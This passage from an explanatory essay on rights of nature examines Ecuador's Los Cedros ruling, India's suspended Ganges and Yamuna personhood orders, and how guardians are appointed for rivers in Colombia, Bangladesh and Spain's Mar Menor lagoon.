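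On 10 November 2021, seven judges voted for the judgment and two dissented. Inside Climate News' *Ecuador's High Court Affirms Constitutional Protections for the Rights of Nature* reported that the two abstained, but the court's certificate records their votes as dissents.

### What lives in the forest

Much of the judgment describes the wildlife of Los Cedros, one of the last fairly intact pieces of old-growth forest in western Ecuador. About 96 per cent of that forest was gone by 2000. The 178 species at risk in Los Cedros include the jaguar, the brown-headed spider monkey and the spectacled bear. The Constitutional Court slightly overstated the danger when it described all 178 as at high risk of extinction, since 53 of them were in the lowest category, "near threatened".

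A study that compared four remnants of cloud forest in the region found 157 species only in Los Cedros, 106 of them orchids. Biologists had barely begun to catalogue the forest's species, and nobody had properly studied its bats. In three nights, biologists collected 40 species of caddisfly, an aquatic insect, and about 15 were probably new to science. More than 60 previously unknown species of fruit fly pollinate a single species of orchid there.

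This evidence described the forest but didn't measure what mining would do to it, and the judges acknowledged that no technical study of that question existed. Exploration had so far done modest damage, so the mayor's case depended on harm that had not happened yet. Government inspectors found a trail about 1.5 kilometres long, wider in places than the permit allowed, and about 100 square metres of cleared vegetation.

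### Precaution under Article 73

The ministry and ENAMI argued that nature had suffered no damage, because exploration was only beginning. ENAMI added that the effects of mining were well known, so the state only had to manage them through the usual permits.

The court answered by distinguishing prevention from precaution. Prevention applies when people know an activity's possible effects and how likely each one is, and it requires the state to reduce the known harm. Precaution applies when people don't know how likely the effects are, or don't even know all the possible effects. The court gave lead and asbestos as examples of substances that harmed many people while scientists were still uncertain about them.

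For precaution to apply, a judge has to find two things:

1. The activity carries a risk of serious and irreversible damage.
2. Scientists are uncertain about that damage, because they disagree, lack information or face a system too complex to predict.

The state must then take effective and timely protective measures. A ban is one option, and the court said that judges must apply the principle reasonably and proportionately.

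Los Cedros met the first condition because so many of its species were already close to extinction, and losing one can lead to the loss of others that depend on it. It met the second because the forest was too complex and too little known for anyone to estimate how mining would affect it or the national park next door. Article 73 says that the state "shall apply" precautionary measures, so the ministry had no discretion to ignore the risk and should have refused the permit.

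The companies could in theory have defeated this argument with evidence that mining was safe, but they offered none. ENAMI's environmental management plan mostly copied out legal provisions. Even a diligent company would have had trouble, because the judges put the burden of proof on the developer but thought it impossible to study the probabilities adequately in a forest this complex, so the rule comes close to a ban on mining in places like Los Cedros.

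Enrique Herrería, one of the seven judges in the majority, objected to this part of the reasoning. He argued that scientists hardly ever finish debating a subject, so a test that depends on uncertainty could apply to almost anything. He would have asked only whether there were credible signs that the project could cause extinctions, destroy an ecosystem or permanently alter natural cycles. This narrower test is rather attractive because it would also have protected Los Cedros, while leaving more room for projects elsewhere.

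In *The Los Cedros Forest has Rights* (Verfassungsblog, 2021), Gustavo Prieto raised a similar concern and added that the court had made itself the final judge of scientific questions that environmental agencies normally decide. Agustín Grijalva, who drafted the judgment, partly concedes that point in a later essay, *Rights of Nature and the right to a healthy environment*, where he writes that judges must examine the evidence impartially but must eventually adopt a position based on their own understanding of the facts. In this case the agency had left the judges little to defer to, because its permit was computer-generated without any analysis of the forest.

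### What the court ordered, and what happened

The court also found that the government had violated the neighbouring communities' rights to water, to a healthy environment and to consultation. The failure to consult was enough on its own to void the permit. If that had been the only fault, the ministry could have consulted people and issued the permit again, and Cornerstone said after the ruling that it was considering a new application. Nature's rights added a lasting restriction, because the court prohibited mining and every other kind of extraction that threatens those rights in the forest.

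It gave further orders to three bodies:

- ENAMI and its partners had to leave, remove anything they had built and pay for replanting.
- The environment ministry had six months to start work on a management plan with local communities and scientists, and a year to rewrite its permit rules.
- The Ombudsman's Office, a public body that defends people's rights, had to inspect the forest every quarter and go to court if necessary.

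Mining stopped, but the other orders have gone less well. Cepeda-Hanley reports that the ministry did not improve its licensing process or take the required measures for fragile ecosystems. OpenGlobalRights' *Are Rights of Nature Working?*, which builds on a study of how the state carried out the ruling, also concludes that the state has to make up for lost time. The state still needed to support the forest's scientific station and enable local communities to take part. An order to stop is easier to enforce than an order to plan and manage, partly because neighbours can see a drilling rig but may not notice that a ministry has missed a deadline.

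Lower courts have not always followed the precedent. In 2022 the Loja Provincial Court refused to protect the Fierro Urco wetland because it was not a forest. This is a poor reading of Los Cedros, where the Constitutional Court said that nature's rights apply across the whole country. In the Intag Valley, however, a court revoked a mining project's environmental licence because of "very serious methodological issues" that put frogs and other species at risk. The University of Vermont reports that 9 of the 23 frog species recorded in that concession were on the international list of endangered species. Inside Climate News' *How the Drug War and Energy Transition Are Changing Ecuadorians' Fight* reports over 70 Ecuadorian cases involving nature's rights.

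### Rivers and the coast

In other rulings the Constitutional Court has dealt with activities that nobody expected to end, such as farming, fishing and building cities. In September 2021 it struck down part of the national environmental law that had allowed "other productive activities" in mangrove swamps, because the phrase was vague enough to cover almost anything. Shrimp farming, Ecuador's second-largest industry after oil, can still expand, but only outside the mangroves.

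The Aquepi River case of December 2021 went furthest in putting the constitution's broad language into measurable terms. The water authority had approved taking 440 litres a second from the river to irrigate farms elsewhere. The court found that this was more than the river could spare in the dry season, and that officials had relied on inconsistent measurements. It then set out what to examine in such cases, in more specific terms than any of the four values in the Whanganui settlement. A river's structure includes its depth, sediment, flow and water quality, and its functions include supplying habitat and controlling floods. Its evolutionary processes show in the variety of life it has supported over time.

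A month later the court ruled for the Monjas River in Quito. The city had let new neighbourhoods spread over ground that used to absorb rain, and had channelled the runoff into the river, which eroded its banks. The plaintiffs owned a historic estate on one bank. The court went beyond protecting the estate and ordered the city to restore the river under a plan that covered the whole affected area.

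### Attempts to change the law

President Daniel Noboa, who took office in 2023, has tried to expand mining and oil production. In July 2025 he dissolved the environment ministry and moved its functions to the Ministry of Energy and Mines. This made the body responsible for the Los Cedros management plan part of the ministry that promotes mining.

Noboa also proposed an assembly to write a new constitution, which more than 60 per cent of voters rejected in November 2025. Environmental groups had warned that a rewrite could remove the rights of nature, but support for those rights does not fully explain the result. According to Cepeda-Hanley, the strongest opposition was to a separate proposal to allow foreign military bases.

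The government then turned to ordinary legislation. In February 2026 the National Assembly voted 77 to 70 for a law that replaces environmental licences for mining with "simplified authorizations". By the end of April, three groups of Indigenous and environmental organisations had challenged the law in the Constitutional Court, and one had asked the judges to suspend it during the case. The challengers have a strong precedent in Los Cedros, where the court held that an automatic permit could not replace a real study of a fragile ecosystem. But even a win might not change much. In 2023 nearly 60 per cent of voters chose to end oil drilling in one block of Yasuní National Park. The court gave the state a year to dismantle the operation, but by May 2026 the government had closed 10 of the 247 wells.

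Ecuador's constitution has protected nature's rights from repeal, but not from changes to the agencies and permits that put them into practice. Similarly, in 2026 New Zealand's Parliament kept the Whanganui River's legal personhood but replaced the planning law through which that status had the most effect.

### The case for and against open standing

A great advantage of open standing over an appointed guardian is that a government or company cannot capture it, because there is no appointment to influence and no single budget to cut. Persuading one of the three coalitions to drop its challenge to the mining law would have left the other two in court. Open standing also allows people who know an ecosystem well to be plaintiffs, such as the Cofán, who knew their river, and the biologists at Los Cedros, who knew its orchids.

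But nobody is required to enforce nature's rights. Tanasescu points out that the constitution created no institution to monitor them. When the local government ignored the Vilcabamba ruling, no guardian had a duty to go back to court. The Ombudsman's Office comes closest to being a guardian. It joined the lawsuit over the Piatúa and has the task of inspecting Los Cedros, but it must also defend human rights across the whole country.

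The law did not require plaintiffs to have a personal stake, but most of them had something to lose. The estate on the Monjas was in danger of collapse, and the communities on the Aquepi drank from the river. Los Cedros attracted scientists, artists and celebrities from far away, but few places are that famous. A little-known ecosystem with no people living nearby has the same legal rights, but probably nobody would go to court to enforce them.

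People who speak up for nature also risk fines and prosecution. In April 2026 an electoral tribunal fined Yasunidos, the group behind the Yasuní vote, $18,000 over a $10 discrepancy in its campaign accounts. After protests against a mine at Palo Quemado in 2024, more than 70 people faced terrorism charges. Volunteers take these risks without the salary and some of the legal protection that an official guardian would have.

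Plaintiffs can also disagree about what is best for nature. *Where Nature's Rights Go Wrong*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, uses the example of a hydroelectric dam that would replace fossil fuels but flood the habitat of an endangered species. One plaintiff could oppose the dam and another could defend it, both in nature's name, and Article 71 gives neither priority. Two guardians of one river would have to settle such a disagreement between themselves, but in Ecuador a judge has to settle it using whatever evidence the plaintiffs bring. A badly prepared plaintiff can also lose a case that a better one would have won, and the resulting ruling can harm other forests.

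These weaknesses matter less when nature holds only protective rights than they would if it held assets. Anyone can object to a mine on a forest's behalf, but if anyone could also spend the forest's money, the money would soon be gone. Ecuador has largely avoided this problem by not giving nature money. At Los Cedros, the companies had to pay for the replanting, but the court did not set up a fund for the forest.

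## How an Indian court made officials the guardians of the Ganges

In March 2017 two judges in the north Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons and appointed three government officials to act for them. Less than four months later the Supreme Court suspended the order. The judges had relied mainly on the law of Hindu temples, under which a god can own property. They had no statute like New Zealand's to work from, and no constitutional rights of nature like Ecuador's.

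### How a deity owns a shop

If a merchant gives a shop to a temple's idol so that the rent will pay for its worship, Indian law treats the idol as the shop's owner. A human manager, the shebait, collects the rent, arranges the ceremonies and brings lawsuits in the idol's name. In 1969 the Supreme Court held that the state could tax an idol through its shebaits. The court quoted older rulings that compared the shebait to the manager of an infant's inheritance. It also quoted an English judgment from the reign of Edward I, which said that a church "is always under age".

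Suppose the shebait sells the shop to a cousin for half its value. Ordinarily only the shebait can sue for the idol, but ThePrint reports that the Supreme Court made an exception in 1966. If the shebait is negligent or has wronged the deity, a worshipper can sue as next friend to recover the property. Temple law therefore gives the idol a permanent manager, as Stone wanted for rivers, and allows something like Ecuador's open standing when the manager fails.

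A deity usually becomes a legal person only after people install and consecrate its idol. In a 2026 case reported by LiveLaw, devotees sued on behalf of an idol of Lord Rama that had supposedly received a gift of land. They admitted that nobody had ever installed the idol, so the judge held that there was no legal person to own the land or sue for it. Images that worshippers regard as self-revealed, meaning made by nature, need no consecration, which helps anyone who wants to treat a river as a deity.

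The Supreme Court of India's *M Siddiq v. Mahant Suresh Das* (2019) is the leading modern statement of this law. It concerned a site in Ayodhya where many Hindus believe that Lord Ram was born, and where a mosque stood until a crowd demolished it in 1992. In one of the lawsuits, the deity and the birthplace sued through a next friend. A religious order, the Nirmohi Akhara, claimed to be the deity's shebait. If it was, the next friend could sue only by showing that the order had acted against the deity's interests. The judges rejected the order's claim, let the next friend's suit go ahead and decided it in the deity's favour. They also ordered the government to provide land elsewhere for a mosque.

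The judges accepted the deity as a legal person but not the land. They said an idol's personality came from the religious purpose of the people who endow it, which the law protects by treating the idol as the owner of their gifts. Making the land a person would put it beyond rival claims and make the usual rules on ownership, possession and time limits pointless. According to The Hindu, the judges also feared that worshippers would seek the same status for plots associated with a god's wedding or departure for heaven.

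The Ganges is hard to classify as either deity or land. Hindus worship it as a goddess, but farmers, towns and power companies use its water, banks and bed. The Uttarakhand judges, who ruled two years before the Ayodhya judgment, did not discuss the distinction.

### A lawsuit about government land

In 2014 Mohammad Salim, a resident of the pilgrimage city of Haridwar, sued over illegal building on government land. The case also involved a long dispute over water and public property between Uttarakhand and Uttar Pradesh, the larger state it had separated from in 2000. In December 2016 the court ordered officials to evict two occupants and banned mining in the bed of the Ganges. It also gave the central government three months to set up a Ganga Management Board, which the law dividing the two states had required.

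The occupants were still there in March 2017, and a central government official told the judges that neither state was cooperating over the board. The judges called this "a sign of non-governance". They gave the district magistrate of Haridwar seven days to carry out the evictions or face suspension.

The judges then turned to the rivers, which they thought were in danger of disappearing. Natural Justice's case summary, *Mohd. Salim v. State of Uttarakhand and Others* (2020), estimates that the two rivers supply water to over 500 million people. *Indian Court Recognizes Rivers as Legal Entities* (Narain, 2017) cites an estimate that towns along the Ganges discharge more than 3 billion litres of untreated sewage into it every day.

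In the High Court of Uttarakhand's *Mohd. Salim v. State of Uttarakhand* (2017), the judges declared both rivers and all their tributaries to be legal persons and living entities, with the "rights, duties and liabilities of a living person". They placed three officials in loco parentis, or in the position of parents:

- the director of Namami Gange, the central government's programme for cleaning up the Ganges
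- the chief secretary of Uttarakhand, the state's most senior civil servant
- the advocate general of Uttarakhand, the state's chief lawyer, who also had to represent the rivers in all legal proceedings

O'Donnell (2018), in *At the intersection of the sacred and the legal*, and many others describe the rivers as legal minors, though the declaration does not use that word. The judges did quote a Supreme Court ruling that likens an idol to a minor and its shebait to a guardian, and they acted under parens patriae, a court's traditional power to protect those who cannot protect themselves.

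Some of the judgment's language closely resembles that of the Whanganui settlement, which became law on the same day. Both texts mention "spiritual and physical sustenance" and require the guardians to promote the river's health and well-being. The New Zealand statute also sets out how to appoint, pay, audit and remove the guardians, but the Indian judgment covers its guardians in two short paragraphs and gives them no budget, staff, term of office or duty to report. Its closest reference to money is a citation of a 1972 ruling that a deity can sue as a pauper.

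Narain welcomed the protection for the rivers but worried about the reasoning, because the judges said they were acting to protect "the faith of society" and referred only to the faith of Hindus. Narain feared that tying national identity to Hinduism would exclude religious minorities. Krishna (2017) supported the ruling in *Aren’t Rivers Juristic, Legal Persons And Living Entities?* but also thought this part of it hasty, and took Salim's petition as evidence that Indians of every faith revere the Ganges.

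### Glaciers, meadows and air

Ten days later the same two judges went much further, in a separate pollution case whose petitioner had asked them to extend personhood to the Himalayas, glaciers and other waters. They had already decided that case but had kept it open to supervise compliance, a common practice in Indian environmental litigation. They heard the parties at length but took no written replies, reasoning that the application raised a pure question of law.

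In *Lalit Miglani v. State of Uttarakhand* (2017), the High Court of Uttarakhand declared glaciers, rivers, lakes, forests, meadows, springs, waterfalls and the air to be legal persons. The judges noted that the Gangotri glacier, the source of the Ganges, had retreated by more than 850 metres in 25 years. They gave these entities rights equivalent to those of human beings and said that harming them would count as harming a human. They wrote that "plucking of one leaf" damages the environment universally, but did not explain what the ruling would mean for someone who cut down a tree.

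The second order improved on the first by limiting the guardians' responsibility to natural features in Uttarakhand and by naming some guardians from outside the state government, including M.C. Mehta, a well-known environmental lawyer, and Balram K. Gupta, an academic at a judicial academy. The chief secretary could also add as many as seven public representatives for communities living beside rivers, lakes and glaciers.

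This time, an official reported that the central government had released 8.62 billion rupees for sewage treatment and for restoring the Ganges, and the judges praised the government for it. But the government kept control of the money, and the guardians again received none of their own.

### Who pays when the river floods

A minister in Uttarakhand at first welcomed the rivers' new status, but the state soon appealed to the Supreme Court. Such petitions are not public in India until the court decides them, so Dialogue Earth's *The dilemma of rights to nature* pieced together the state's arguments from newspaper reports and officials' remarks. According to Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, the state also argued that flood victims might sue the guardians. The state had reason to worry, since floods in Uttarakhand had killed thousands of people in 2013.

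Suppose the Ganges floods and destroys a guesthouse in Haridwar. The river now has the liabilities of a living person, so the owner sues it. The owner would normally have to show that the river meant to cause the damage or failed to take reasonable care. A river can't intend harm or be careless, so the case would probably fail. Even if it succeeded, the river would have no money to pay.

The owner might then pursue the three officials. Dialogue Earth thought that the order exposed them to lawsuits over damage the rivers caused. However, the judges had quoted a textbook passage that suggests the officials would not be liable, because the acts of an idol's human agents bind the idol and not the agents. This does not quite settle the matter, since the passage concerns acts such as signing contracts, and nobody acts on a river's behalf when it floods. The judges could have settled it in a sentence,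 as New Zealand's Parliament did when it shielded Te Pou Tupua's members from personal liability.

The owner's best claim would be against the government, if it had mismanaged a dam or allowed building in a dangerous place. That claim does not depend on the river being a person. Manoj Mishra of the river campaign Yamuna Jiye Abhiyaan dismissed the state's objection, telling Down To Earth that flood victims had encroached on the flood plain. His answer is too harsh, because some people build there with official permission. It also doesn't address the related worry, mentioned in OsloMet's *The Ganges and Yamuna Rivers*, about compensation for the families of people who drown.

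Someone tried to use the river's new status. *Of Ebbs and Flows* (Jolly and Menon, 2021) cites a report from early May 2017, about six weeks after the judgment, of a legal notice addressed to the Ganges.

The advocate general, S.N. Babulkar, asked whether the guardians were now supposed to stop the millions of people who bathe in the Ganges because it is holy. They probably were not, since legal rights can have limits, as Stone pointed out about cutting down trees. But the judges had not set any, so the guardians could not be sure.

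### A river longer than its guardians' authority

The Ganges leaves Uttarakhand near the beginning of its course and flows through four more Indian states before it enters Bangladesh. The first order covered the whole river, yet two of the river's three guardians worked for Uttarakhand. In its petition, the state argued that its chief secretary could not instruct other states or the central government, and that the constitution gives the central government the power to regulate rivers that cross state borders.

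This objection rests partly on a confusion between guarding a river and governing it. The guardian of a child in Uttarakhand has no authority over a factory in Bihar, but can still sue the factory if it poisons the child. The river's guardians could likewise have sued over pollution in another state. The state also overlooked the third guardian, who ran a national programme.

Even so, Uttarakhand's officials cannot inspect a tannery in Uttar Pradesh or demand its records, and they have little reason to spend their own state's money on suing it. If they sued another state over water, they would be subject to the law on disputes about shared rivers, which recognises only state governments as parties. Krishna wanted Parliament to widen that law. Krishna also argued that if a guardian lost authority because a river crossed a border, India could not have declared the Ganges its national river,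 because Nepal and Bangladesh share it. That is a fair argument against giving up on guardians, but it leaves open which official should deal with the tannery.

### Suspended since 2017

The Supreme Court of India considered the state's appeal, *The State of Uttarakhand v. Mohd. Salim* (2017), on 7 July 2017. Its two-sentence order notified the other side of the appeal and suspended the High Court's order "in the meantime". The court gave no reasons and did not decide whether a river can be a legal person.

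Many accounts get this wrong. *Rivers do not have same rights as humans* (2017), a news report, reported that the court had ruled that the rivers could not be "living entities". According to OsloMet's page, the Supreme Court overturned the decision in March. Krishna complained about such misreporting within two months of the stay.

The appeal has moved slowly. In November 2017, an office report in a related Supreme Court of India appeal, *Smt. Mahmuda v. Mohd. Salim and others*, listed the state's case as pending. The central government had separately appealed against the glacier order. By December 2019 the Supreme Court had grouped the two appeals, which in Jolly and Menon's view effectively suspended both orders. Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Rivers and Rights* still described the rivers' order as stayed in January 2025, and so did Down To Earth's *Tamil Nadu's Tamirabharani or Porunai river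 is now a legal person* in August 2026. The rivers' personhood therefore seems to have been suspended for more than nine years without a final ruling.

Other Indian judges have kept using the idea in the meantime. The Uttarakhand court extended it to animals in 2018. In late July 2026 the Madras High Court declared the Tamirabharani, a river in the southern state of Tamil Nadu, to be a deity and therefore a legal person. Down To Earth reports that the judges relied on the river's divinity because the Supreme Court had refused in 2023 to extend personhood to non-human things. They had evidence that in three weeks people had collected ninety tonnes of clothes and two tonnes of ash from the river, waste from funeral rites on its banks. The judges set conditions to stop the pollution and told state officials to enforce them. In effect they answered Babulkar's question about bathing by using a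 river's holiness as a reason to restrict religious practices that harm it.

Calling the river a deity fits the temple cases better than calling it a living person, but the Ayodhya judgment may still weaken both rulings. In that case, the plaintiffs argued that a sacred place was itself a legal person, and the Supreme Court refused to recognize it as one. A lawyer for the rivers would have to persuade the same court that a sacred river is more like an idol than like a sacred plot of land. It would help to show that personhood leaves other people's property and water rights intact, as New Zealand's statute explicitly does. The Uttarakhand judges did not address those rights.

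### Which faults were avoidable

The judges' worst mistake, and an easily avoidable one, was choosing guardians from the government they had just criticised. The advocate general was supposed to represent the rivers in every case, including cases against the state, the advocate general's own employer. The conflict arose almost at once, when the state appealed against the rivers' personhood. The record of the 7 July hearing lists two lawyers for the state and nobody for the rivers. It also notes that the opposing party, who had no lawyer, was absent.

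Temple law already had a remedy for this, since a worshipper can act as next friend when a shebait works against the deity's interests. The judges borrowed the role of shebait but did not mention that of next friend. They could also have appointed independent guardians from the start, as they partly did ten days later.

The Supreme Court could have dealt with much of the territorial problem by appointing a guardian for the whole Indian length of the Ganges. A court in Bangladesh later did something similar when it made a national commission the guardian of that country's rivers. But because the Ganges crosses the border between the two countries, appointing a guardian for the entire river would require a treaty rather than a ruling by either country's courts.

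The lack of money is harder for judges to fix. They can order a polluter to pay for repairs, or order a government to spend, but they do not control taxes and must rely on the losing side to obey. New Zealand's Parliament, by contrast, could vote NZ$30 million for the Whanganui. In the temple cases, a donor usually first gives property, which then needs a legal owner. The Ganges became a legal person without receiving any property, so its guardians had to depend on their departments' budgets.

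Judges also decide cases based on whichever parties happen to be in court. Salim's suit involved Uttarakhand, Uttar Pradesh and the central government, but the order affected every state along both rivers. By contrast, the Whanganui settlement took years of negotiation, during which iwi and officials could raise questions about liability, existing water rights and who would pay. The Uttarakhand judges moved from a dispute over evictions to the legal status of two rivers in a single judgment. Jolly and Menon consider the rulings an encouraging shift but conclude that the judges paid too little attention to the legal consequences of such vague rights. A more careful court could hear more parties and write more detailed rules, but legislatures are better equipped for that work.

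One advantage of courts is that they can keep a case open and call officials back to explain themselves. The Uttarakhand judges used this power vigorously, and a threat to suspend a magistrate is a stronger sanction than anything in the Whanganui statute. Courts can use this power without making the river a legal person. On 8 October 2026, the Supreme Court was still supervising the removal of encroachments from the banks of the Ganges in Patna, and gave the government of Bihar another 12 weeks to clear them (Chacko, 2026, *Daily Court Digest*).

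## How guardians are chosen, paid and checked

A river can't notice when its guardian misses a hearing or becomes friendly with the owners of the factory upstream, and it can't replace the guardian the way a landlord can replace an agent who keeps the rent. Someone else therefore has to do all the checking, such as a court, an auditor, another guardian or a member of the public.

An infant cannot challenge a neglectful guardian either, but relatives often notice the neglect, and the child can demand to see the accounts once grown up. A river never becomes able to do this, so a guardian who neglects it may never have to answer to it.

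### Six designs compared

By June 2024 there were more than 500 rights-of-nature initiatives around the world. *Representing Rights of Nature*, written by May, Bruce and colleagues for an environmental policy clinic at SOAS University of London, surveys those that give nature a representative. It finds that legislatures tend to define a guardian's powers more clearly than courts do, but considers most of the arrangements too new to judge by results. The table compares six designs, including the three from earlier sections.

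| Design | Who appoints | Term | Duty to act | Money | Control over the guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint appointees (Whanganui, New Zealand) | Iwi and the Crown together | 3 years | Must act in the river's interests | NZ$200,000 a year for 20 years, plus income from the river's fund | Iwi and the Crown can remove a member if both agree |
| Serving officials (Ganges and Yamuna, India; suspended) | High Court | While in their posts | Must promote the rivers' health | None of their own | No procedure for removal |
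| Any citizen (Ecuador) | Nobody | One lawsuit | None | Plaintiff's own | Nobody can remove a plaintiff, but others can sue too |
| Ministry and communities (Atrato, Colombia) | Government and seven local organisations | No fixed term | Must represent the river | Ministry's budget; very little for the communities | A court supervises the ministry |
| Public commission (all rivers, Bangladesh) | Government | Permanent body | Must protect the rivers | Government allocation | Government, through appointments and budget |
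| Mixed committees (Mar Menor, Spain) | Two governments, town councils, local organisations, research bodies | 4 years for most members, renewable twice | Must monitor the lagoon's rights and propose measures | Grants, donations and own income; members unpaid | Members leave when their term or office ends; anyone can sue for the lagoon |

Every design except Ecuador's gives government employees or nominees at least part of the guardian's job, even though governments also license mines and build dams. May and colleagues see some benefit in this, because officials bring expertise and know how policy works. But a guardian is weak if it depends entirely on officials' goodwill. The Australian state of Victoria has a 12-member Birrarung Council to speak for the Yarra River, which is not a legal person. The council cannot go to court, so ministers may ignore its advice.

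### The Atrato's fourteen guardians

The Atrato flows from the Andes to the Caribbean through Chocó, in north-west Colombia. Afro-Colombian and Indigenous communities depend on it for drinking water, food and transport. Illegal gold miners have damaged the river's channel and polluted its water with mercury, which can harm children's nervous systems. The organisation Tierra Digna sued on the communities' behalf, using the *acción de tutela*, a constitutional lawsuit that people normally bring to defend their own individual rights.

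In judgment T-622 of November 2016, the Constitutional Court recognised the Atrato as a holder of rights and ordered several ministries to clean it up. The judges relied partly on "biocultural rights", the rights of ethnic communities to look after their territories under their own laws and customs. In line with this reasoning, they had the state provide one guardian, which became the environment ministry, and the communities provide the other.

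The communities doubted that one person could speak for all of them, so they chose fourteen guardians, a man and a woman from each of seven local organisations (Rafto Foundation, *The Collegiate Body of Guardians of the Atrato River*, 2026). The guardians document illegal mining, teach people along the river about pollution and their rights, and press the authorities to carry out the judgment.

They have done this for ten years with few resources, in a region that armed groups dominate. A guardian who inspects a mine in Chocó takes a risk that no member of Te Pou Tupua faces. The Rafto Foundation, which gave them its 2026 human rights prize, cites a count of 120 environmental activists killed worldwide in 2024, 48 of them in Colombia.

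The authorities have destroyed some of the miners' machinery and started to restore damaged land, but most of the clean-up the court ordered has not been done. Pulzo's *La minería ilegal de oro de aluvión en Chocó crece* (2026) reports findings by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime that illegal gold mining in Chocó grew in 2025 despite the state's efforts to control it. It would be unfair to blame the guardians for this, since they cannot evict armed groups. Their work has probably kept the judgment from being forgotten, though that is a much smaller achievement than cleaning up the river.

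Colombian judges still deal with rivers one at a time. In October 2026 the Constitutional Court recognised the Ranchería River in La Guajira as a holder of rights (Semana, *Corte Constitucional reconoce al río Ranchería, en La Guajira, como sujeto*, 2026). A 20-article bill introduced that August, PL 140-2026, would replace this approach with a general law. Senator Esmeralda Hernández filed it with organisations that campaign to protect water (Vargas, *Colombia da un paso histórico en el cuidado del agua*, 2026). Its supporters want to turn the court decisions into a national framework for protecting, restoring and governing rivers (International Rivers, *Environmental and Social Organizations Welcome the Introduction of Colombia’s River Rights Bill*, 2026). A general law could also cover rivers that nobody has yet sued over.

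### A commission for every river in Bangladesh

In 2016 a Bangladeshi human rights group asked the High Court to stop people from illegally building on and filling in the Turag, a river near Dhaka. In January 2019 the court made every river in the country a legal person and appointed the National River Conservation Commission as guardian of them all.

Parliament had already created the commission in 2013 to prevent the illegal occupation and pollution of rivers and to promote social and economic development. It has a chairman and up to five other members, drawn from fields such as hydrology, river engineering, environmental science and human rights work. No seat is reserved for people who live beside a river. The government funds the commission, which operates under the Ministry of Shipping.

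May and colleagues report that every project affecting a river needs the commission's approval, but that the commission has no authority to stop polluters. A company planning a bridge, for example, has to ask the commission first. But if a factory owner pours dye into the river without asking, the commission can only record the factory's name and rely on another agency to act.

The judges seem to have seen this gap. They told the government to criminalise river pollution and encroachment, and told local authorities to list the polluters and map the country's waters. A 2020 draft bill would have let the commission penalise polluters itself, but the commission still lacked that power when May and colleagues wrote. They conclude that the ruling has not led to sustained action against offenders.

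Compared with the Indian officials, the commission was a sensible choice. It has national authority, relevant expertise and some money, and looking after rivers is its main job. But it has to protect all of Bangladesh's rivers with six members and a budget that the government controls, and it cannot punish anyone.

### The Mar Menor's three committees

The Mar Menor, on Spain's south-eastern coast, is the largest saltwater lagoon in Europe. It averages only four metres deep, and a 22-kilometre strip of land separates it from the Mediterranean, according to the law published in Spain's official gazette (BOE, 2022). Nitrates and phosphates reach it mainly from intensive farming. In 2016 algae turned the water into what people called "green soup".

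Teresa Vicente, a professor of legal philosophy at the University of Murcia, led a campaign to make the Mar Menor lagoon a legal person. Citizens in Spain can propose a law to parliament if they collect 500,000 signatures. *El Mar Menor y sus derechos* (Grodira and Siyez, 2026) reports that the campaign collected 639,826 in a year, and that only the Vox party opposed the resulting bill. Law 19/2022 gives the lagoon the right to exist and evolve naturally, and to be protected, conserved and restored.

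In November 2024 the Constitutional Court upheld the law against a challenge, describing the lagoon as a new type of legal person with powers to defend its own existence and recovery. The law also allows people outside the official guardianship to go to court. According to the law firm GA_P (2025), the judges explained that someone who brings such a case acts in the lagoon's name, and that the lagoon is the true party.

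The detailed rules for the guardians came only in February 2025, in BOE's *Real Decreto 90/2025, de 11 de febrero* (2025). They divide the work among three bodies:

- The Committee of Representatives proposes measures to protect the lagoon. It has three national officials, three regional officials and seven residents.
- The Monitoring Commission has 19 guardians, who check whether people respect the lagoon's rights and choose the seven residents. Town councils appoint eight, and organisations of businesses, unions, farmers, fishers, environmentalists and others appoint the remaining eleven.
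- The Scientific Committee chooses indicators of the lagoon's health and assesses it every year. Universities and research bodies appoint its members.

The chairs of the three bodies jointly represent the Mar Menor lagoon. They decide by majority, within the limits of what their own bodies have agreed. The lagoon can have a tax number, which lets its guardians hire staff and buy services in its name. When the three bodies started work on 29 May 2025, the lagoon had been a legal person for more than two and a half years without its full set of guardians.

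The Committee of Representatives soon found it difficult to make decisions. A proposal needs the support of at least seven of the 13 members, including at least four residents and all three officials from one of the two governments. Two officials, one from each government, can therefore block a proposal that the other 11 members support.

Before the end of 2025, Vicente and the secretary, Alfonso Manzano, resigned. According to Alicante Today's *Resignations shake newly formed Mar Menor oversight committee*, they complained that proposals to make the guardianship work were repeatedly delayed or blocked. Both governments denied this and said the committee had approved everything on its latest agenda. Some observers noted that the chair was about to rotate anyway.

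Alicante Today says the voting rule requires support from both governments, but under the decree support from one is enough. Murcia's regional officials therefore could not have blocked a proposal that the national officials and four residents supported. Either at least one national official also withheld support, or the proposals in the complaint never reached a vote.

The committee kept working without Vicente. El Latido's *La Tutoría del Mar Menor exige información a las administraciones* (2026) describes its meeting on 1 October 2026, when it agreed to:

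- ask the water authority about pumping, aquifers and work on the channels that drain into the lagoon
- ask the regional government how far it had applied the limits on fertiliser and farming
- write to the regional assembly, in the lagoon's own name, opposing changes to Murcia's law on protecting it
- promote training for judges about the lagoon's legal status

The letter concerned a proposal by the governing Partido Popular that the assembly had agreed to consider in September. Europa Press' *La Asamblea tramitará la reforma del PP* (2026) reports that the proposal deals with whether people who break the law on the lagoon should lose their subsidies. This work is useful but consists almost entirely of asking questions and stating positions. Ramón Pagán, another guardian, told Grodira and Siyez that the regional government had never contacted the lagoon's legal representatives, whereas the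 national environment ministry kept them informed.

People who know the lagoon well disagree about its condition. Vicente says some vanished species are returning, while Pagán still calls the situation critical. Both could be right, since a few species can return while the lagoon is still in poor health.

### Capture

A guardian is captured when it begins to serve the people it should be watching, which can happen without bribery. Ecuador's environment ministry became an example in 2025, when the president merged it into the ministry that promotes mining.

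The usual remedy is to add guardians appointed by different groups. In Te Urewera, a forested region in New Zealand, the Tūhoe people gained a majority on the board after three years, so the government's nominees could no longer outvote them. At the Mar Menor lagoon, farming and livestock organisations fill four of the 19 seats on the Monitoring Commission, although farms are the main source of pollution. The other members can outvote these four, but the four can tell them what farmers would accept. Members from outside the town councils must have a record of defending the lagoon, and the group behind the original campaign supervises their selection.

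Fourteen guardians from seven organisations are also harder to bribe or frighten than one. This matters because armed groups in Colombia try to win over local organisations or destroy them, as the Rafto Foundation describes.

### Conflicts of interest

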